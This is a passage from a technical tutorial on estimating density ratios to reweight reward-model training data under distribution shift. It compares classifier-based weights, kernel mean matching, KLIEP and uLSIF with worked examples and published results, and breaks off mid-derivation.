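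Calibration also can't restore a distinction that the classifier fails to make. Suppose its inputs don't show how close the cup is to the edge, so regions B and C get the same score. Together they contain 3,600 policy states and 300 labeled ones, so the calibrated c is 0.923 and the weight is 3 in both regions. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, and the average weight over the labeled states is 1, as it should be. But the weighted estimate of the reward model's error is 14%, about half the true error. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) states more generally that calibration is possible even when the learned ratio is a poor approximation of the true one.

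### Regularization, early stopping and capacity

Choices that seem minor for classification can change the weights considerably. Regularization, for example, penalizes large coefficients, which pulls c toward the policy's share of the pool. That share is 0.8 here, and c = 0.8 gives a weight of 1. A penalty strong enough to halve the distance, in logits, between each state's c and 0.8 would reduce region C's weight from 12 to about 3.5.

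Stopping training early often has a similar effect. A neural network usually starts with nearly the same output for every state and separates the two sets gradually, so the extreme weights tend to appear last. Training for too long makes the weights on new states more extreme. For example, if c rises from 0.98 to 0.999 on a held-out labeled state, its weight goes from about 12 to 250.

A classifier with too little capacity (the range of patterns it can represent) merges regions that need different weights, while one with too much can memorize individual states. Published methods often use small classifiers. Malmir and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units in their simulation and trained it for 4 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the reward model. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring AI agents as they work, estimates its ratios from a verifier's scores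 for each step. Logistic regression on a few hundred examples was enough to keep false alarms at the intended rate. These inputs had few dimensions, so the results are weak evidence of how small classifiers would perform on camera images.

Logistic loss on held-out episodes penalizes both underfitting and overconfidence, so an engineer can use it to compare settings. The loss is very insensitive to errors in the largest weights, so checking the counts in the highest-scoring groups is also worthwhile.

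### Logistic loss and the alternatives

A loss is proper if predicting the true probability minimizes its expected value. Every strictly proper loss leads to the same density ratio, given unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier. With limited data, some error is unavoidable, and the loss affects where it is largest.

Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, compares losses by writing each as a Bregman divergence, a measure of the distance between the true ratio w and the estimate ŵ:

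B(w, ŵ) = E_pL[φ(w) − φ(ŵ) − φ′(ŵ)(w − ŵ)]

Each loss has its own convex function φ. The second derivative φ″(r) measures how much a small error costs when the ratio is near r. For balanced sets, the costs are:

| Loss | φ″(r) | Cost at r = 12 compared with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 / [r(1 + r)] | 1/78 |
| Exponential, used in boosting | r^(−3/2) | 1/42 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 1 / r | 1/12 |
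| Least squares | 1 | 1 |
| Zellinger's exponential weighting | e^(2r) | about 3.6 billion |

The logistic loss penalizes an error of a given absolute size much less at large ratios, which often matter most for weighting. A 10% error, however, adds about 1.8 times as much loss at a ratio of 12 as at a ratio of 1, because 10% of 12 is a larger absolute error.

Zellinger designed a loss that emphasizes large ratios and tested it on 484 tasks involving text, images and motion-sensor data. In each task, importance weights helped choose or combine models for a new kind of data. The new loss was among the best in 56% of the comparisons, against 23% for least squares, 17% for the exponential loss and 13% for the logistic loss. But the differences in accuracy were small. On product reviews, where the new loss and the logistic loss differed most, the average accuracy when combining models was 78.9%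 with the new loss and 77.4% with the logistic loss. On images, the two were almost equal.

These results don't give a strong reason to abandon the logistic loss. A classifier trained with it outputs a probability, which makes it easy to calibrate, and the loss stays stable when a few ratios are very large. Emphasizing ratios as strongly as e^(2r) could let a handful of states dominate the fit in a case like the cup example.

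Another approach is to train a network to output the ratio itself by estimating an f-divergence. This is a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, each defined by a convex function f. For any positive function w,

D_f(d_π ‖ p_L) ≥ E_dπ[f′(w)] − E_pL[f*(f′(w))]

where f* is the convex conjugate of f, f*(t) = max over u of [ut − f(u)]. The two sides are equal when w is the true density ratio, so a network that maximizes the right side estimates the ratio.

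One common version of this method is the logistic loss in another form. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to constants, f(u) = u log u − (1 + u) log(1 + u). If we set c = w / (1 + w), then f′(w) = log c and f*(f′(w)) = −log(1 − c). The right side becomes E_dπ[log c] + E_pL[log(1 − c)], which is the negative of the logistic loss for balanced sets. Each average is over one set, so this form needs no correction for set sizes. It is just as sensitive to errors at large ratios.

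### An early use in reinforcement learning

Sinha and colleagues used this Jensen-Shannon objective to reweight a reinforcement learning agent's past experience. Many algorithms store this experience as transitions in a replay buffer and use them to train a value function, which predicts total future reward from a state and action. An old transition may come from a policy that behaved quite differently from the current one, so the value function's errors on it may matter less.

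They kept a "fast" buffer of 10,000 recent transitions and a "slow" one of 1 million. A network with two layers of 256 units estimated how much more common each state-action pair was in the fast buffer. The algorithm then multiplied each squared error in the value function by

w̃ = w^(1/T) / average of w^(1/T) over the slow buffer

Dividing by the average is self-normalization, and the temperature T, set to 5, strongly flattens the weights. Applied to the exact weights in the cup example, it would reduce region C's share of the total weight from 60% to about 10%.

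Sinha and colleagues added the weights to two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and tested them on simulated robots. The table gives the average of the best scores from five runs.

| Task | SAC | SAC, weighted | TD3 | TD3, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,004 | 2,395 | 2,486 | 3,003 |
| Walker | 3,862 | 3,855 | 4,212 | 5,159 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,548 | 7,037 | 4,295 | 6,184 |
| Ant | 3,138 | 3,857 | 2,969 | 3,864 |
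| Humanoid | 5,515 | 6,436 | not reported | not reported |

Weighting raised the score in eight of the nine comparisons, though for SAC on the half-cheetah the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. A simpler method that favors recent experience scored lower than weighted SAC on all five tasks, which suggests that the learned ratio did more than favor recent data. On the humanoid, the correlation between the value function's predictions and the returns that followed was 0.74 with weighting and 0.41 without.

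The ratio network classified only 73.1% of transitions correctly when separating the final humanoid policy's experience from that of earlier versions. Temperatures from 2.5 to 10 worked about equally well on the walker, but T = 1, which leaves the estimated ratios unflattened, slowed learning on both the walker and the humanoid. Sinha and colleagues attribute the slowdown to overfitting by the ratio network.

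These weights multiplied errors in the value function, not errors in predicting an expert's labels. The simulator supplied the reward for every transition. The experiments therefore support using classifier-based weights in reinforcement learning, but they don't test whether the weights improve a reward model.

### Recent uses

Pandian and Baheri used a classifier to reduce the effect of corrupted data on imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded behavior. They trained it to distinguish a small set of trusted trajectories from a large set that included corrupted ones. Its odds, limited to between 0.001 and 2, set each trajectory's weight in training. On four simulated robots, the weighted method kept over 80% of its original performance when 60% of the trajectories were corrupted, while ordinary imitation kept roughly half. They also report strong results when every trajectory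 was corrupted, which weighting alone can't easily explain because there were no clean trajectories left to favor.

In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) trained robots from separate demonstrations of safe behavior and fast behavior. They used classifiers with the logistic loss to estimate the ratio of each state-action pair's frequency in each set of demonstrations to its frequency in all the recorded data. The method used the size of the ratio for speed but only its ranking for safety, rejecting pairs that scored below nearly all the safe demonstrations. Using the ranking doesn't require calibrated classifiers or knowing what share of the recorded data was safe. The resulting policies met the safety limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. On a real mobile robot, the policy reached its goal in all 10 trials without coming too close to an obstacle, and the best alternative reached it in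 8.

Malmir and colleagues' work at Meta is closer to reweighting expert labels because they use their weights in the training loss of a reward model. The model predicts whether a person will click on an advertisement, and the company uses it to compare new policies for choosing advertisements before trying them on users. The training data come from the current system, but a new policy may choose different advertisements for the same people.

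Malmir and colleagues estimated the density ratios using a classifier with one class for the current system and one for each candidate policy. They averaged the ratios across the candidates and used the result to train one shared reward model. They also tried training a separate reward model for each candidate, weighted toward that candidate alone. The table shows how often each method picked the best of up to six candidates in 350 simulated trials, grouped by the effective sample size (ESS) of the exact weights as a share of the number of records.

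| Overlap | No weights | Weighted toward all candidates | Separate model per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, ESS below 40% | 67% | 81% | 75% |
| Medium, 40% to 70% | 87% | 91% | 83% |
| High, 70% or more | 96% | 98% | 90% |

Weighting toward all the candidates helped most when overlap was low, reducing the average error in the estimated click rates from 7.2% to 2.65%. When overlap was high, the error rose slightly, from 1.59% to 1.86%. Separate weighting did worse than no weighting at medium and high overlap, perhaps because the weights are more extreme when they aren't averaged across policies. Pooling also made the weights less extreme for the cup policies.

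The benefit was smaller on real traffic. With five candidates, weighting toward all of them raised the rate of correct choices from 36% to 40% and lowered the average error in the estimated click rates from 14.1% to 11.6%. The top candidates were nearly tied, and the order of the leading two reversed in 24 of the 50 random samples of the data. Malmir and colleagues therefore recommend testing them on users before choosing.

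## Estimating the ratio with kernel mean matching and KLIEP

A classifier gives the density ratio indirectly, through the odds that a state came from the policy. The best-known methods that estimate it directly are kernel mean matching (KMM), the Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) and unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF). They are more than 15 years old, but *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) still lists KMM, KLIEP and least-squares fitting as options for estimating an unknown ratio.

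An older approach is to estimate the two densities separately and divide one by the other. The division magnifies errors wherever the labeled density is small. If an engineer estimates region C's share of the labels as 2.5% instead of 5%, its weight doubles from 12 to 24. *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning (Feng and Tian, 2024) also points out that the ratio can be simpler than either density. If the labeled states and the policy's states differ only in where the cup is, the ratio depends only on the cup's position. Estimating each density separately would still require modeling everything else that varies, such as the lighting.

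### Kernels

A kernel k(s, s′) is a function that measures how similar two states are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(s, s′) = exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel measures the similarity of two states. It equals 1 when the states are identical and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. Two states a distance σ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two states 3σ apart have a similarity of 0.01.

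Each kernel also corresponds to a list of features Φ(s), which may be infinitely long. The kernel value k(s, s′) is the inner product of the two states' feature lists, so an algorithm that needs only inner products can use the features without computing them.

The cup example needs only a simple kernel, which equals 1 if two states are in the same region and 0 otherwise. Its feature vector is (1, 0, 0) for a state in A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The average of these vectors over a set of states gives the share of states in each region, which is (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) for the labeled states and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the policy's states.

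### Kernel mean matching

KMM chooses a weight for each labeled state so that the weighted labeled states have the same average features as the policy's states. Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, introduced the method in 2006. Write s_i for the labeled states, w_i for their weights and t_j for the policy's states. KMM minimizes the squared distance between the two averages:

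‖ (1/n_L) Σ w_i Φ(s_i) − (1/n_π) Σ Φ(t_j) ‖²

The choice of features determines whether matching their averages recovers the density ratios. Feng and Tian compare KMM with matching ordinary moments, such as the average state and the average squared state. A finite list of moments cannot determine the weights, and even an infinite list can fail, because two different distributions sometimes share all their moments. The Gaussian kernel avoids this problem because it is universal, meaning that its features can be combined to approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of states. Different distributions therefore always have different average features, so with unlimited data, only the density ratios produce an exact match.

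Expanding the square turns the problem into a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimize ½ Σ_i Σ_m w_i w_m k(s_i, s_m) − Σ_i κ_i w_i

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and |(1/n_L) Σ w_i − 1| ≤ ε

where κ_i = (n_L / n_π) Σ_j k(s_i, t_j)

The number κ_i is large when many of the policy's states are close to labeled state i, and a larger κ_i raises that state's weight. The double sum penalizes large weights on labeled states that are close together, so a crowded group splits its weight among its members. With 1,000 labeled and 4,000 policy states, each labeled state in region C has κ = (1,000 / 4,000) × 2,400 = 600. The region's 50 labeled states split this equally, so each gets a weight of 600 / 50 = 12.

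The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

### The cap and the tolerance

The cap B is the largest weight any labeled state can receive, and the tolerance ε is how far the average weight may be from 1. Exact density ratios average 1 over the labeled distribution, but their average over a sample varies by chance. Huang and colleagues show that the standard deviation of this sample average is at most B / (2√n_L), so they recommend a tolerance on the order of B / √n_L. *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching* (2026) uses the same quadratic program and describes this tolerance as a common choice.

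For the cup, KMM returns the exact weights if B is at least 12. Suppose instead that B = 5 and the average weight must be exactly 1. With the region indicators as features, KMM minimizes

(0.7 w_A − 0.1)² + (0.25 w_B − 0.3)² + (0.05 w_C − 0.6)²

Each term compares a region's share of the total weight with its share of the policy's visits. Region C can now have at most 0.05 × 5 = 25% of the total weight, although it should have 60%. The other 35 percentage points have to go to A and B, and the sum of the squared terms is smallest when each gets half. A's share becomes 10% + 17.5% = 27.5%, so its weight is 0.275 / 0.7 ≈ 0.39. B's share becomes 47.5%, for a weight of 1.9.

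The cap therefore changes the weights in all three regions, even though only region C's correct weight exceeds it. Region A gets almost three times its correct weight, and the weighted estimate of the reward model's error is 16.1%, compared with a true error of 27.5%. A looser tolerance reduces this side effect. With ε = 5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.16, the weights for A, B and C are about 0.28, 1.6 and 5. At ε ≥ 0.35, A and B return to their correct weights and only C's is too low.

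Huang and colleagues used much looser settings in their own experiments, with B = 1,000 and ε = (√n_L − 1) / √n_L. With 1,000 labels, ε is 0.97, so the average weight could be anywhere from 0.03 to 1.97. Copying these values leaves the weights almost unconstrained, except that they can't be negative.

### How well the averages match in a finite sample

Even exact density ratios don't match the two averages perfectly, because both are averages over samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between them under the exact ratios is at most

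(1 + √(−2 log(δ/2))) · R · √(B² / n_L + 1 / n_π)

where R is the largest possible length of a feature list, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. The bound doesn't depend on how many dimensions the state has, but it grows with the largest ratio.

For the cup, with B = 12 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1.41, which is uninformative because the distance can't be much larger than that when the weights average 1. The typical distance under the exact weights is only about 0.09, and nearly all of it comes from the labeled sample. Adding labels in region C would therefore improve the match a good deal, while recording more of the policy's states would barely improve it. Huang and colleagues caution that their result doesn't guarantee the estimated weights are close to the true ratios.

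In 23 experiments with deliberately biased selection of training examples, kernel mean matching (KMM) always gave a lower error than training without weights. In 13 of the experiments, it also did better than weights based on the true selection probabilities.

Estimated weights can beat weights based on the true probabilities, probably because KMM adjusts to the sample at hand, while the exact ratio is correct on average over all possible samples. Suppose that, by chance, only 40 of the 1,000 labels came from region C instead of 50. With the exact weight of 12, those labels would have a total weight of 480 instead of 600. KMM would give each a weight of 15, restoring the total to 600. A well-calibrated classifier can make a similar adjustment, since its odds also reflect the actual counts.

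Later work extended the theory from matching features to estimating averages of labels. Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, derive confidence bounds for such an estimate. How quickly the estimate improves with more data depends on how regular the relation between states and labels is and how rich the kernel is. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) describes KMM as one of the few methods with guarantees that cover the whole procedure. Classifier-based weights had no such guarantees, so the paper proves some for logistic regression, under specific assumptions about the model.

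Much of this theory assumes that the states are independent, but consecutive states in an episode are not. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) analyzes the dependent case. It still assumes that the random errors in the labels are independent given the states. An expert who becomes stricter during an episode would violate this assumption.

### Why the kernel width is hard to choose

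KMM returns one weight for each labeled state rather than a function that gives a weight for any state. If an expert labels more states, the engineer has to solve the quadratic program again. The kernel width is also hard to choose, because without a function the engineer can't directly check the weights on states left out of the fit.

The kernel width can change the weights greatly. With a very narrow kernel, each labeled state is similar only to itself, so the kernel gives almost no information about which labeled states are near the policy's states, and KMM weights them all nearly equally. If the kernel is very wide, all states look alike. Very different sets of weights then match the averages almost equally well, and the solver may return extreme ones.

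It is hard to choose a kernel width by comparing the accuracy of the resulting reward models. Without expert labels on the policy's states, the only unbiased way to measure that accuracy is to weight the errors on labeled states, which requires the weights being estimated.

A common shortcut is to set σ to the median distance between states. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) note in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* that this can be useful but has no strong justification. The shortcut also does not help with choosing B or ε.

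### Deriving KLIEP from the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KLIEP avoids the tuning problem by fitting a function ŵ(s) that can be evaluated at any state. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*.

If ŵ is a good estimate of the density ratio, then ŵ(s) p_L(s) should be close to d_π(s). KLIEP measures how close they are with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

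KL = E_dπ[log (d_π / (ŵ p_L))] = E_dπ[log w] − E_dπ[log ŵ]

The first term on the right does not depend on ŵ, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the second average, the mean of log ŵ over the policy's states. The engineer can compute this mean from recorded states without knowing either density.

On its own, this objective would have no maximum, because doubling ŵ everywhere always raises the logarithm. KLIEP therefore requires the weights to average 1 over the labeled states:

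maximize (1/n_π) Σ_j log ŵ(t_j), subject to (1/n_L) Σ_i ŵ(s_i) = 1

The policy's states push up the weights near them, while the constraint, which is computed on the labeled states, discourages large weights where there are many labels.

The usual model for the ratio is a sum of Gaussian kernels:

ŵ(s) = Σ_l α_l k(s, c_l), with every α_l ≥ 0

The centers c_l are states the policy visited, because it takes more kernels to describe the ratio where it is large, and it is largest where the policy often goes and labels are rare. Sugiyama and colleagues used up to 100 randomly chosen centers. Many of the fitted coefficients tend to be zero.

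With region indicators in place of Gaussian kernels, the cup example can be solved by hand. The problem is to maximize

0.1 log α_A + 0.3 log α_B + 0.6 log α_C, subject to 0.7 α_A + 0.25 α_B + 0.05 α_C = 1

At the maximum, the derivative of the score is proportional to the derivative of the constraint, so 0.1 / α_A = 0.7μ, 0.3 / α_B = 0.25μ and 0.6 / α_C = 0.05μ for some number μ. Substituting these into the constraint gives μ = 1. The weights are then 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.143, 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2 and 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, which are the exact density ratios.

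### The ascent-and-projection algorithm

When the kernels overlap, no such simple solution exists, so KLIEP alternates between improving the score and restoring the constraints. We write b_l for the average value of kernel l over the labeled states.

1. Start with positive coefficients α.
2. Take a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest.
3. Add (1 − b·α) b / (b·b) to α. This is the shortest move that brings the average weight back to 1.
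4. Set any negative coefficients to zero.
5. Divide α by b·α, because step 4 may have changed the average weight.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the coefficients stop changing.

For the cup, b = (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). If the algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and uses a step size of 1, the derivatives of the score are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so step 2 gives weights of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. Their average over the labeled states is 1.175, and step 3 reduces them to 0.88, 1.22 and 1.58. Region C's weight has risen and region A's has fallen, but region C's weight would need many more steps to reach 12.

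The algorithm stops at the correct weights, 0.143, 1.2 and 12. The derivatives there are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the same as b, so step 2 moves the weights in the direction of b and step 3 moves them back by the same amount.

### Cross-validation on the policy's states

KLIEP's score is the average of log ŵ over the policy's states, so an engineer can compute it on states left out of the fit. To choose the kernel width, the engineer divides the policy's states into, say, five folds, fits ŵ on four of them and computes the score on the fifth. After repeating this for each fold and each width, the engineer keeps the width with the highest average score and refits on all the states. As with the classifier, each episode should stay within a single fold.

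Kernels that are too narrow score poorly because ŵ is close to 0 at any left-out state far from every center, and its logarithm there is a large negative number. Kernels that are too wide also score poorly, because they can't make the weights high in one place and low in another. In the cup example, the exact weights score 1.35, and equal weights everywhere score 0. Halving region C's exact weight, and raising the other two in proportion to keep the average at 1, would lower the score to 1.16.

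This method suits reward models because labeled states are usually scarce and policy states are easy to generate. Every fit uses all the labeled states, whereas five-fold cross-fitting of a classifier leaves out a fifth of them each time.

### Least-squares fitting

Least-squares fitting uses the same sum of kernels but minimizes the squared error of the weights, averaged over the labeled distribution:

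½ E_pL[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_pL[ŵ²] − E_dπ[ŵ] + constant

The unknown ratio w disappears from the middle term because w·p_L = d_π. We can estimate both remaining averages from recorded states. With kernel values φ_l(s) = k(s, c_l), the objective becomes ½ αᵀHα − hᵀα, where H_lm is the average of φ_l φ_m over the labeled states and h_l is the average of φ_l over the policy's states.

Kanamori and colleagues first solved this problem with the requirement that no coefficient be negative. They could trace the solution for every strength of regularization at once, but numerical errors built up along the way. uLSIF drops the requirement and adds a ridge penalty, (λ/2) Σ α_l², which makes large coefficients costly. The solution is then a single formula:

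α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h

Here I is the identity matrix. uLSIF sets any negative coefficients to zero afterward. With 100 kernels, the main work is solving 100 linear equations, which takes a fraction of a second.

Tuning σ and λ by leave-one-out cross-validation is also fast, even for many candidate values. The procedure removes one labeled state and one policy state, refits the model, and repeats this for the other pairs. Removing a labeled state changes H so simply that a standard matrix formula gives all the refitted solutions without solving the equations again.

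With the region indicators, H has 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each weight is the region's share of visits divided by its share of labels plus λ. With λ = 0.05:

- A: 0.1 / (0.7 + 0.05) ≈ 0.13
- B: 0.3 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 1
- C: 0.6 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 6

The penalty hardly affects region A's weight but halves region C's, because λ is as large as region C's share of the labels. Ridge regularization therefore reduces weights most where labels are rarest, which is often where the weights are largest.

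| Method | w_A | w_B | w_C | Average weight | Estimated error of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.143 | 1.2 | 12 | 1 | 27.5% |
| KMM, B = 5, average weight 1 | 0.39 | 1.9 | 5 | 1 | 16.1% |
| uLSIF, λ = 0.05 | 0.13 | 1 | 6 | 0.64 | 15.0% |

KLIEP's advantage in this table comes from the settings, since KMM with a cap of 12 and uLSIF with λ = 0 would also return the exact weights. Part of uLSIF's error is a matter of scale, because its weights aren't constrained to average 1. Dividing its estimate by the average weight of 0.64 raises it to 23.3%, much closer to the true value.

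uLSIF is convenient when the policy changes often. H depends only on the labeled states and the centers, so after a policy update the engineer only has to recompute h. If the new cup policy spends 5%, 20% and 75% of its time in the three regions, the same formula immediately gives weights of 0.07, 0.67 and 7.5. The centers will eventually need replacing, once the policy visits states far from all of them.

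### When a region has no labels

Suppose again that 75% of the labels come from region A, 25% from B and none from C. The exact ratios average 0.4 over the labeled states, and an average that far below 1 reveals the missing region. KMM and KLIEP normally force the average toward 1, which hides the lack of overlap.

If the weights had to average exactly 1, KMM would return 0.53 for A and 2.4 for B. These weights give an estimated error of 8%, when the true error is 27.5%. The weights look unremarkable, but you can detect the problem from the distance that KMM minimizes, which stays large even at the best weights.

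KLIEP would return 0.33 for A and 3 for B. Region C's coefficient no longer appears in the constraint, so the algorithm can raise it without limit. The score rises with it, even on left-out policy states, so cross-validation does not catch the problem. The convergence proofs in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) rule this out by assuming that every kernel's average value over the labeled distribution is above some minimum. An engineer can check this assumption by looking for centers with b_l close to zero.

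uLSIF doesn't fix the average weight, so its average would fall to 0.34. But the ridge penalty had already reduced it to 0.64 when every region had labels, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean that a region is missing.

### One family of objectives

KLIEP, least-squares fitting and logistic regression all minimize a Bregman divergence between the true ratio and the estimate. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, used this divergence to put existing ratio estimators into a single framework. Zellinger's comparison of classifier losses used the same divergence. After dropping the terms that don't involve ŵ, it becomes

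E_pL[φ′(ŵ) ŵ − φ(ŵ)] − E_dπ[φ′(ŵ)]

The first average is over labeled states, and the second is over the policy's states. Each choice of the convex function φ gives a different method.

| Method | φ(r) | Averaged over labeled states | Averaged over policy states, then subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | r² / 2 | ŵ² / 2 | ŵ |
| KLIEP | r log r − r | ŵ | log ŵ |
| Logistic regression | r log r − (1 + r) log(1 + r) | log(1 + ŵ) | log[ŵ / (1 + ŵ)] |

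KLIEP's constraint fixes the labeled average at 1, so only the logarithm matters. The last row is the logistic loss for balanced sets, written in terms of the ratio instead of c. As in Zellinger's comparison, least squares emphasizes large ratios the most and the logistic loss the least.

KMM has a less direct connection to the family. If ŵ is a weighted sum of the features in Φ, the gradient of the least-squares objective is

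E_pL[ŵ Φ] − E_dπ[Φ]

This is the difference in feature averages that KMM drives toward zero. KMM therefore looks for weights at which the least-squares objective would stop improving, but it treats each weight as a separate unknown instead of fitting a function.

In *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2009) found a similar connection between KMM and a variant of KLIEP. Their log-linear version models the ratio as exp(α·ψ(s)) divided by its average over the labeled states, where ψ(s) is a list of features. The ratio is then always positive, and the optimization problem has no constraints. The gradient is the difference between the average features of the policy's states and the weighted average features of the labeled states. One way of solving the problem has the same objective as KMM but produces a function that can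 be cross-validated.

### The original comparisons

Sugiyama and colleagues compared KLIEP with KMM, logistic regression and separate density estimation. In the first test, the labeled points came from a standard Gaussian with 1 to 20 dimensions. The target distribution was the same Gaussian shifted by 1 along the first axis. They used 100 labeled points and 1,000 target points, and repeated each setting 100 times. They then fixed the dimension at 10 and varied the number of labeled points from 50 to 150. To measure accuracy, they scaled the true and estimated weights to sum to 1 and averaged the squared differences between them.

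The error of separate density estimation rose sharply with the number of dimensions. The direct methods had smaller errors when their kernel widths were suitable. KLIEP with a cross-validated width was significantly more accurate than both logistic regression and density estimation with cross-validated widths. KMM worked well at some widths and poorly at others.

This test was fairly easy. The true ratio, exp(x₁ − ½), is smooth and depends only on the first coordinate x₁, however many dimensions there are. The shift was also mild, since the exact weights have an expected effective sample size (ESS) of about 37% of the number of labels, compared with 13% for the cup.

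The comparison was also unfavorable to classifiers because its logistic regression used Gaussian kernels, whereas one on the plain coordinates could have represented this ratio exactly. Tsuboi and colleagues later ran a similar test in which the target was also narrower than the labeled distribution. Logistic regression and log-linear KLIEP were both slightly more accurate than the original KLIEP, perhaps because the original had no regularization.

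The second test used the weights to train prediction models on nine benchmark datasets with 7 to 21 dimensions. Sugiyama and colleagues chose 500 test examples, favoring those with high values of one randomly picked input, and drew 100 training examples from the rest. The table gives the test error relative to training without weights, so values below 1 are improvements. Each figure is an average over 100 runs.

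| Method | Average of nine datasets | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP, cross-validated | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| KMM, width 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| KMM, width 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| KMM, width 1 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| Logistic regression, cross-validated | 1.07 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| Separate density estimation, cross-validated | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.22 |

KLIEP was the only method that improved on unweighted training for every dataset, although the average gain was just 5%. KMM's results depended heavily on the kernel width. At a width of 0.01, KMM made almost no difference, as one would expect if the kernel was so narrow that the weights were nearly equal. At a width of 1, it nearly doubled the error on one dataset.

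Logistic regression's poor average comes entirely from four closely related datasets, on which its error averaged 1.24. On the other five, its error averaged 0.94, about the same as KLIEP's 0.95. The results suggest that KLIEP is less likely than a classifier to increase the error, but they don't show that it is generally better.

Sugiyama and colleagues used small prediction models, with 50 kernels, so that weighting could make a difference. A large neural network might have gained less from weighting. The benchmark inputs were also short lists of numbers, not images.

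### Cost and choice of method

The time and memory KMM needs depend mainly on the number of labeled states, because its quadratic program compares every labeled state with every other. With 10,000 labeled states, the table of kernel values has 100 million entries and takes up about 0.8 gigabytes. With 1 million, it would take up 8 terabytes. The policy's states affect the program only through κ, which the engineer computes once, so KMM remains practical with 1,000 labeled states and a million policy states.

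KLIEP has the opposite problem, since each step of the algorithm uses all the policy's states. The log-linear version scans them only once, to compute their average features. For the cup, it would reduce the policy's 4,000 states to three numbers. Tsuboi and colleagues report that computation time was nearly independent of the number of target points in their tests, which used up to a million.

All these methods work best on a short list of informative features, such as the cup's position and the gripper's height, because Gaussian kernels on raw images rarely measure similarity usefully. A classifier can learn its own features, so it is the usual choice for images. With suitable features, however, the direct methods avoid some of a classifier's weaknesses. *KMM-CP* (2026) uses KMM to keep the error rates of prediction sets reliable under covariate shift, partly because classifier-based weights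 can be sensitive to calibration and vary widely when overlap is poor. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) uses KMM to estimate how valuable different training datasets are for language models.

The computing requirements in the table are for a labeled set and a policy set that each have the stated number of states. KLIEP, uLSIF and the classifier use 100 kernels.

| Method | Output | Tuning | Cost at 10,000 states | Cost at 1,000,000 states | When to prefer it to a classifier |
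|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMM | Weights for the labeled states only | No reliable method for σ, B or ε | 0.8 GB of kernel values, then a quadratic program | 8 TB of kernel values, so impractical without approximation | Few labels, and a few known features whose averages should match |
| KLIEP | A function that gives a weight for any state | Cross-validation on policy states | About 2 million multiplications per step | About 200 million per step, repeated for each fold and width | Few labels, many policy states and a short list of features |
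| Log-linear KLIEP | A function | Cross-validation on both sets | One scan of the policy's states, then about 1 million multiplications per step | One scan, then about 100 million per step | As for KLIEP, but with far more policy states than labels |
| uLSIF | A function | Fast leave-one-out cross-validation | About 100 million multiplications for each width | About 10 billion for each width | Frequent policy updates that require new weights each time |
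| Logistic classifier | A function, after converting the odds | Logistic loss on held-out states | About 2 million multiplications per pass | About 200 million per pass, which can be split into small batches | Not applicable |

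## How the estimators fail on high-dimensional observations

The cup example has only three regions, so an estimator has to find only three weights. A camera image has thousands of pixel values, and reweighting can fail on such inputs for two reasons. The exact density ratio may be so extreme that the weights would be useless even if an engineer knew them perfectly. Or the exact ratio may be moderate but the estimator gets it badly wrong, which is the only one of the two problems that a better estimator can fix.

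### When even the exact weights are useless

Suppose a state is a list of d numbers. The labeled states follow a standard Gaussian distribution, where the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The policy's states follow the same distribution, except that every coordinate has mean 0.5. In one dimension this shift is small, and even the best possible classifier would correctly identify which set a state came from only 60% of the time.

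Write m for the vector of differences in means, so that ‖m‖² = 0.25d. Dividing one density by the other gives

w(s) = exp(m·s − ‖m‖²/2)

With many labels, the ESS as a share of the number of labels approaches the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. The average weight is 1. Over the labeled states, m·s is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖m‖², so exp(2m·s) averages exp(2‖m‖²). Therefore

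E_pL[w²] = exp(2‖m‖² − ‖m‖²) = exp(‖m‖²)

ESS / n_L ≈ exp(−‖m‖²) = exp(−d/4)

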